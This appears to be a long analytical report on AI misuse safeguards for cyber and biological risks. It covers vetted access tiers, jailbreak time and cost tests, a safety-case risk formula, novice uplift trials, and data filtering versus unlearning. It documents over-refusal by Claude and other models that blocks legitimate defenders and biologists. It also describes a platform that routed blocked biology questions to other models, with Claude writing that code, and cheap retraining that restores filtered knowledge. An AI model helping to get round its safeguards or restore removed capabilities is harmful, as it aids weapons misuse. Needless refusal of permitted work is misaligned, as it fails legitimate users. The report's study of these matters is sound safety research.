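Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference to the advanced requests because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. The specialised model refuses much less often but is not always more capable. In one test it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but in another it was worse at finding and reporting flaws. The public therefore already has a model with much of the same ability, and OpenAI depends on refusals and filters to keep that ability from misusers, who would not need the specialised model if they got past both.

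Professional credentials are weak evidence of good intentions. Bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies, can apply for Defense Access. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September cases claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies they had also robbed. Such a person could probably demonstrate experience, but they would take a considerable risk by handing over a passport and letting Anthropic keep a record of their work.

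The programmes also address the theft of API keys. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer allow long-lasting keys in that tier. If the seven-day rule had applied to the victim whose key the ShinyHunters operator used for three weeks, the key would have expired within a week.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

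These restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a typical case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocked a request to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that most software developers use. OpenAI admits that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

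None of this is a measured error rate. OpenAI's 1.5% comes from requests that the company chose because they were advanced, and it intends to refuse most of them when they come from people it hasn't vetted. To measure how much blocking hinders defenders, a developer would have to sample real requests from people doing authorised work, count how many it blocked and estimate how much time those people lost.

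Even an accurate filter would block mostly legitimate requests if misuse were rare. Suppose users make a million cybersecurity requests a day and 1% are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would stop 9,000 malicious requests and 49,500 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. If vetted users made half of the legitimate requests and the filter let them all through, it would wrongly block only 24,750, without helping any unvetted attacker. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why developers accept the expense of checking people individually.

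The remaining burden falls mostly on small and new organisations. A small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Independent researchers cannot apply for that tier. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, and so which security firms have an advantage.

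### Why Fable's absence proves little

The misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Attackers would ordinarily have good reason to want the most capable models, but Anthropic says that safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may therefore have tried them and gone back to other models.

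There was little time to observe them, though. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the suspension kept it offline for most of that month. The public could therefore use it for only about nine weeks of the nine months in the report. Suppose that Fable would have attracted a fifth of misusers while it was available. Over the whole period it would then have attracted about 5%, and the chance that none of the six cyber groups Anthropic describes would have chosen it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, even if its safeguards had no effect. (This assumes that each group chose one model independently of the others.)

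Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, or still been investigating it when the report came out. Mythos-class models were open only to selected customers, so their absence is even less surprising. If Fable's safeguards deterred attackers, some of them did serious damage with Anthropic's other models instead.

### If open-weight models catch up

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that access limits fail once equally capable models are widely available. A little extra training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. A restricted model might also leak, or another developer might reproduce it. They have in mind a skilled attacker who wants money but lacks the time or staff to attack many targets by hand.

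An attacker like this can profit even if most attempts fail. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000, so an average attempt earns $5. If an AI model can make an attempt for $1, the attacker makes an average profit of $4 per attempt. Friction that raised the cost to $3 would leave a smaller profit, while at $6 the attacker would lose money. A capable open-weight model would bring the cost back down for anyone who could run it, however much other developers restricted theirs.

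The main reply is that access limits need to last only long enough for defenders to fix the flaws that new models can find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that these partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time Anthropic announced it would add about 150 more organisations. By October Anthropic was offering later Mythos models to any individual who qualified for Defense Access. The first partners therefore had about six months' head start on other legitimate users, though people who would misuse the models may have to wait longer.

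The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If they began with 10,000 known flaws and fixed 5% of the remainder each week (an invented rate), about 5,100 would be left after three months, 2,600 after six and 700 after a year. Publishing a fix can also create a short-term danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among the habits of opportunistic criminals. An organisation that is slow to install updates could therefore be worse off for a while.

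Developers don't expect the head start to last long. Anthropic said in 2026 that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner", according to IDM, an Australian trade publication. This is a forecast, not a measurement of how far behind open-weight models are, and Anthropic has a restricted model to promote. The delay will also vary by attacker. A well-funded group can run the best open-weight model as soon as it comes out, but the forum members who found offline models slow and disappointing will have to wait until a good one runs on hardware they can afford.

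## AI and biological weapons: what safeguards cost novices and scientists

Far fewer people try to make biological weapons than hack computers or make fake sexual images, but one success could be catastrophic. Stopping most users is therefore less likely to prevent most of the harm than it is for those other kinds of misuse. A chatbot could refuse 95% of dangerous biology questions and still stop only people who were asking out of curiosity.

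Attacks are also too rare to show whether a safeguard works. Suppose one happens every 20 years on average and a safeguard halves that rate (both figures are invented). The chance of five years without an attack rises from 78% to 88%, so an attack-free period is likely either way. Researchers instead study the steps before an attack, such as whether novices can get expert answers, whether they can use them in a laboratory, and how long it takes to defeat a safeguard.

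### Novices who got expert answers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, many of them dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons). Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, with or without AI. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

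People in the AI condition could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the controls, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for those with AI, or about three and a half times as high.

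On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22%. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of these tests.

AI made no significant difference on the longest task, which involved designing a virology experiment. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Both groups had received the paper describing the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, AI helps novices partly by helping them find the right source.

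Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information, based on notes the participants wrote after each task. The researchers asked for general notes, including any moments when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but did not ask about safeguards directly. They then used software to look for complaints about getting past safeguards, and counted participants whose notes contained none as having little difficulty.

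The software was not very reliable. It found mentions of AI refusals in the notes of 22% of the controls, even though they had no access to AI. The published percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so the software probably counted some people more than once.

Most of these novices still got useful help despite the safeguards. One reason may be that a participant who met a refusal could put the same question to another company's model. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models the virology design task without a human, only two refused most or all of the prompts. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, so they may have known how to get answers from a chatbot even though they were novices in biology.

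### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in summer 2025. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half could use AI in addition to the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

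| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row reflects only four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it, so it can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few completions, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

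Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, leading at 21 of the 22 they tracked.

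Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Handling cells without contaminating them, or recognising when they look unhealthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help safeguards could have taken away. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely as with the internet alone, a perfect safeguard on every model would have prevented about 29% of successes (0.4 ÷ 1.4). At the top of the plausible range for AI's effect, it would have prevented about 62%. The remaining successes would have happened without AI.

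The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. AI might help with these steps too, or these steps might stop most novices no matter what help they had.

Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked on the Zhang study, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this 2026 model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. These findings concern people who already have skills or resources, so they don't show whether a novice with a 2026 model would complete the laboratory tasks.

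### How long experts need

Safeguards have also become stronger since 2025, at least on some models. Developers and governments measure their strength by asking experts to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a broad range of requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives some results from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
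|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| The latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the six-month improvement at 40-fold and adds that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A model can resist biological misuse for hours and still produce other offensive material within minutes because companies have concentrated their defences on the requests they consider most dangerous (second row). A more capable model isn't automatically safer, since the institute attributes most of the difference between companies to the effort each has made, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

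A more recent comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), estimated the average monetary cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, including biology, chemistry and hacking. In July 2026, the researchers tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They based the cost estimate on the random search.

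| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; at least about $14,000 if one exists |

The last figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, which ran the tests. These costs cover all five areas together, so they can be misleading about biology. The experts' jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 in the other four areas, but none was universal for biology. Ten had been universal for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3.

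The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be weaker than the table suggests. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the institute's testers also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. Those tests don't show how long its biology safeguards would last. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the testers reported and describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust.

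People sometimes disagree about whether a model has been jailbroken. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The reported time or cost of a jailbreak therefore means little unless the tester also says which requests it worked on and how useful the answers were.

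An outsider might need much longer than UK AISI's testers to find a jailbreak. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its biology safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, and let it switch off certain defences. But an outsider can copy someone else's working jailbreak in almost no time.

Seven hours would discourage someone acting on impulse, but it is less than 5% of the 156 hours that each participant had in the laboratory trial, and almost no participants completed the core tasks. A one-day delay would hardly affect someone willing to spend months on a weapon. It matters much more whether the jailbreak keeps working.

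### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could use times measured in testing to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote theirs for a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. Their case covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

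The developer first measures how much effort the safeguards impose:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get useful answers. The developer records how long each tester spends and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round account bans, and the developer adds this time to the results.
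4. The developer combines the testers' results into a curve that relates the number of requests answered to the time spent evading safeguards.

The next stage estimates what that effort does to risk. Annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long different people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. In this report's terms, *f(t)* is a measure of determination.

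Safeguards change *p(t)*, because some of a person's time now goes on evading them. Suppose that someone needs answers to *r* requests and would get through *Q* requests a day if the model never refused. If evading the safeguards takes *E(r)* days in total, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q).

In words, someone who needed 30 days before, and now loses 60 days to safeguards, has the same chance of success after 90 days as they used to have after 30. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk if it had never released the assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the second of these uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which seems to be a misprint.)

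In an invented example, ten novices a year make an attempt. Six give up after one month, three after three months and one after nine. Safeguards make each month of useful work take three months.

| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the assistant, no safeguards | With the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
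| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 1 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.016 |

With safeguards, the person who lasts nine months gets only three months of useful work done, so their chance of success falls from 4% to the 1% that three months gave without them. Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.082 − 0.008 = 0.074 expected successes a year. With them it adds 0.008, so the safeguards remove about 89% of the added risk. If an average success killed 10,000 people, the safeguarded assistant would still add 80 expected deaths a year, which the developer would compare with its limit.

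The result depends heavily on the most persistent person. If that person bought a working jailbreak and lost no time, their chance of success would return to 4%. The added risk would rise nearly fivefold, from 0.008 to 0.038, even though the safeguards still worked against the other nine.

The result depends just as much on whether people have to repeat the effort. The example assumes that they lose two months for every month of useful work, which could happen only if the developer kept fixing jailbreaks and banning accounts. If everyone could find a jailbreak in seven hours and use it for the rest of the project, their chances would barely change and nearly all of the 0.074 would remain. A developer that reports only how long its testers took to find the first jailbreak leaves out the more important number, which is how often users would have to find a new one.

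Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Three of them affect the result most:

- The number of attempts is fixed. The model gives safeguards no credit for scaring people off before they start, and it also ignores anyone who tries only because AI has made success seem possible.
- Time is the only thing that AI changes. In reality someone might also give up because they fear being identified, or succeed because the AI noticed a mistake they would never have found themselves.
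- Novices make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards. A real person would probably skip a blocked question and look for the answer elsewhere.

Testing the safeguards cannot determine *f(t)*. Clymer and colleagues would ask specialists to estimate it, but there are very few real attempts for them to learn from. The method also measures only the risk that one assistant adds. If a rival assistant already answers the same questions, the risk without this assistant is higher and this assistant adds less, so its developer could stay within its limit while the total risk remained high.

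Safeguards can fail after release, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue and the developer to correct any serious weakness within a month. In their simulation, the risk took about three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to use it. The developer can use that time to repair the safeguards or restrict access, but only if the harmful project takes months. They say their approach does not suit threats in which a few answers could quickly cause severe harm.

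### What a redacted answer leaves behind

The safety case requires the developer to grade how helpful each answer is. That is easy for a flat refusal, but much harder for an answer with a warning added or a passage removed. A warning leaves all the information in place, while a redaction may remove the crucial part or only something the reader can easily work out. A redaction could therefore stop a novice without hindering a trained biologist, who can fill in what is missing.

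*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examined whether software can detect how much practical detail remains in an answer after a safeguard has acted. The study sorted safeguards' responses to biology questions into four actions: allow, warn, redact and refuse. It then edited answers to remove or add practical detail, and tested whether three AI models could recognise if each edit made the answer more or less usable. The models were right between 36% and 59% of the time, far below the 90% that Mahato had required in advance.

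None of the automatic graders qualified, so Mahato drew no conclusion about whether the redactions removed dangerous content. They may have removed it, but the label "redacted" isn't evidence that they did. Automatic checking may improve, since graders did better when they judged one quality at a time or chose from a few ranked categories instead of giving a precise score.

Mahato also found that it is easy to credit the wrong safeguard. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 with add-on filters, Claude refused all 47 dual-use questions before they reached the filters. The filters therefore contributed nothing useful, even though they seemed to distinguish well between dual-use and harmless questions. The combined system also intervened on 45% to 49% of the harmless questions matched to the dual-use ones.

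That considerably hinders legitimate researchers. On another set of biology questions classed as legitimate, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The questions were chosen to reveal excessive caution, so a working biologist would probably get fewer refusals. Still, a scientist who could not get an answer from Claude had an obvious reason to switch to a competitor, as did anyone who wanted the same information for a weapon.

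Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misusers better than refusals, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Their experiment did not compare the two. Such answers would be dangerous whenever a filter flagged a legitimate question by mistake, since a doctor or vaccine researcher would have no way of knowing that the model had misled them.

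### Scientists who hid where they were

Most research on safeguards focuses on novices, but professional scientists have more of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. All of the scientists got around the company's regional limits.

| Research | How it reached Claude | What the biology safeguards did |
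|---|---|---|
| Changing how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | A platform that served dozens of life scientists | Blocked a grant application; the platform sent blocked requests to a competitor's model |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | US servers and an anonymous email account | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not block it; Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
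| Designing new molecules based on animal venoms | An account in an unsupported region | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | An account in an unsupported region | Mostly did not intervene |

Anthropic describes these people as working scientists, does not accuse them of intending harm, and withholds their names, institutions and countries. Their research could also lead to vaccines, painkillers or earlier warning of a pandemic. The chikungunya project concerned the company partly because of the traits under study, and partly because the work was to take place at a military institute, although the application attributed it to civilian researchers. In the toxin case, the scientist told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague.

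Evading a regional limit is weak evidence of bad intent. A cancer researcher in the same country would also need a reseller or a foreign server to use Claude, and would have the same reason to hide their location. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases were chosen as the most notable, so they can't show how common similar cases are.

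The chikungunya platform is evidence of what skilled people do when a safeguard blocks them. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, its operator was back within days. The developers then made the platform send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers described the task as dealing with excessive refusals.

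An expert in viruses may be a novice at evading AI safeguards, but the scientists who used this platform didn't need to know anything about jailbreaks because its developers handled them for dozens of customers. Safeguards made extra work for the developers and may have led to worse answers for their customers. Anthropic could not see how much the competitor's model helped, so it can't tell how much the block achieved overall.

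The bird flu case looks more encouraging. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked this work on stronger models. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. The friction therefore seems to have reduced what the scientist gained without stopping the research. Someone with a laboratory and years of training can continue without an AI model, just as the skilled programmers in Italy could without ChatGPT.

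In the venom and toxin cases, the safeguards worked as Anthropic designed them. It built the classifier to stop novices from recreating known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, while these scientists were designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. A filter that checks only the request can't tell the two uses apart when the questions are identical. Anthropic concludes that filters should cover the most dangerous material, and that it should offer advanced biology only through vetted access. OpenAI takes the same approach to its most sensitive biological capabilities, and has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as a possible risk.

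Vetting would make it harder for a reseller to serve a dozen anonymous customers from one account, but it is less reliable against a state that hides a weapons programme within genuine research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have answered a developer's questions about their purpose honestly and still have contributed to a weapon.

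## Taking hazardous knowledge out of a model

A model that refuses to help make a weapon may still contain the knowledge needed to make one. Refusal training changes how the model responds, and filters check its inputs and outputs, but neither erases what it learned from its training text. Jailbreaks work because that knowledge is still in the model's parameters. Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out by filtering the training data, or to remove it from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning.

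Both approaches matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can't ban users, recall downloaded copies or stop people from switching off filters.

### Unlearning often hides knowledge

*K-Bench* (2026) describes two families of unlearning methods. The first changes the model's parameters, usually through extra training that makes the model worse at a chosen subject, and this can damage its general ability. The second leaves the parameters unchanged and intervenes while the model is running, for example by altering the question. Methods of this second kind do less damage but may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model could leave them out.

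Changing the parameters also often hides the knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had been trained to unlearn, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Accuracy on these facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied the answers, so they must still have been in the model.

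*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even retraining on harmless text can bring unlearned material back, so a user might restore it by accident. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes such failures to models learning to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. It proposes a method that prevents this suppression and resists retraining better, so unlearning may improve.

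### Deep Ignorance

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this approach. O'Brien argues that a model that hasn't learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

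The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models saw all the data, while others saw a version without documents related to biological threats. The full filter had two stages:

1. A word search looked for about 6,000 suspicious terms, a figure from EleutherAI's summary, also called *Deep Ignorance*. Roughly 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed.
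2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 5% of documents.

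O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer would have given a score of 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder test in which the model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

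The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their tests of general ability because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions, so their results don't measure how much a virologist would lose.

They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject.

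### The price of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on relevant biology papers. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The experiment stopped there, so it didn't measure how much retraining would fully restore the knowledge.

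The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100, and of a single retraining run at about $50. If full restoration took ten times as much retraining, it would cost only about $500.

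Retraining is cheap because the filtered model already knows language, chemistry and general biology, and only has to learn what is missing. A filtered model nearly meets Google DeepMind's standard for successful removal by definition, since restoring the knowledge means teaching it for the first time, apart from whatever the filter missed. Yet someone with the right data could restore the knowledge for less than the price of many household appliances. Even this removal is therefore a form of friction, whose size is

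cost of restoring = gathering the data + computing + skilled work.

Gathering the data may be the largest part of the cost of retraining. The texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues guess that a retraining set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that a truly dangerous one could be harder to assemble. The novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues have less than $30,000 each, so they might not be able to afford the data, though they could afford the computing.

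But only one person has to pay to restore a model. Suppose someone spends $50,000 (an invented figure) restoring one and shares it with 1,000 people. The cost is then $50 per user, and the users need none of the skill. The skilled work may also become cheaper. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI systems may increasingly help users recreate capabilities that developers filtered out.

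### Supplying the missing information

Users can sometimes avoid retraining a model by giving it the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. The questions were meant to be easy for any non-expert who had the summary, so the result shows that the models could find an answer in a text, but not that they could plan a project from many papers.

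Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the summaries. It is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Retraining quickly undid it, however, even on harmless text, which did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack, but no defence held up when a model was both retrained and supplied with a text.

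An expert can easily supply the right paper but probably needs the least help understanding it. A novice may not know which paper to look for, but a model with a search tool could find it. The virology task described earlier suggests that this is part of how AI helps novices. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little because people could use the search engine themselves, but this is less convincing for someone who doesn't know what to search for.

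Filtering should therefore work best against novices when the missing information is hard to find online. It may also help a developer that monitors its model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives classifiers more to detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could also attach a database of sensitive biology to the model for vetted users and withhold it from everyone else.

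### How far the result holds elsewhere

Other researchers have confirmed that filtering resists retraining better than methods applied to a finished model, but they disagree about how much better.

| Study | Subject removed | Largest model tested (parameters) | Retraining that filtering withstood, compared with a method applied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | More than 10 times as much |
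| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 6.5 to 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford, removing documents | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, removing tokens | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times |

The second row comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The studies removed different subjects and compared filtering with different methods, so the ratios are not directly comparable. The last two rows are the most useful to compare because they come from the same experiment. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, so they caught medical passages inside otherwise ordinary text.

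They also report that their largest model, after token filtering, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These figures measure how little medicine the model learned, not how much retraining would restore it. By this measure, token filtering reduced medical knowledge over 200 times as much as document filtering, but restoring it took only about nine times as much retraining (13 ÷ 1.5).

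Filtering is least durable in specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. With filtering, this improvement was 36% as large for viral proteins and 99% as large for other proteins. Filtering therefore weakened the intended ability, but restoring it cost less than $80 even in the largest model.

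The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost about $8,000 to restore, still within the novice's $30,000. This is a very rough projection, and the evidence on larger models is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less.

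In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe an even quicker recovery in Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Less than an hour of retraining on one chip restored the ability to model such viruses, and some related knowledge was detectable in the model without any retraining. Wei and colleagues caution that Evo 2's predictions remain too unreliable for easy use in a weapon.

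These models are cheap to restore partly because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as to models. Such controls would increase the data term in the formula, which matters more than the computing term.

### What developers filter and what biology loses

Large developers filter hazardous material but publish few details. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says its lists of dangerous biological topics informed the design of several frontier models. Filtering practices vary. *Beam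 Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detecting individual harms to future training.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filter lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 ÷ 8.7). Even the model trained on unfiltered data did only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

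This effect is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

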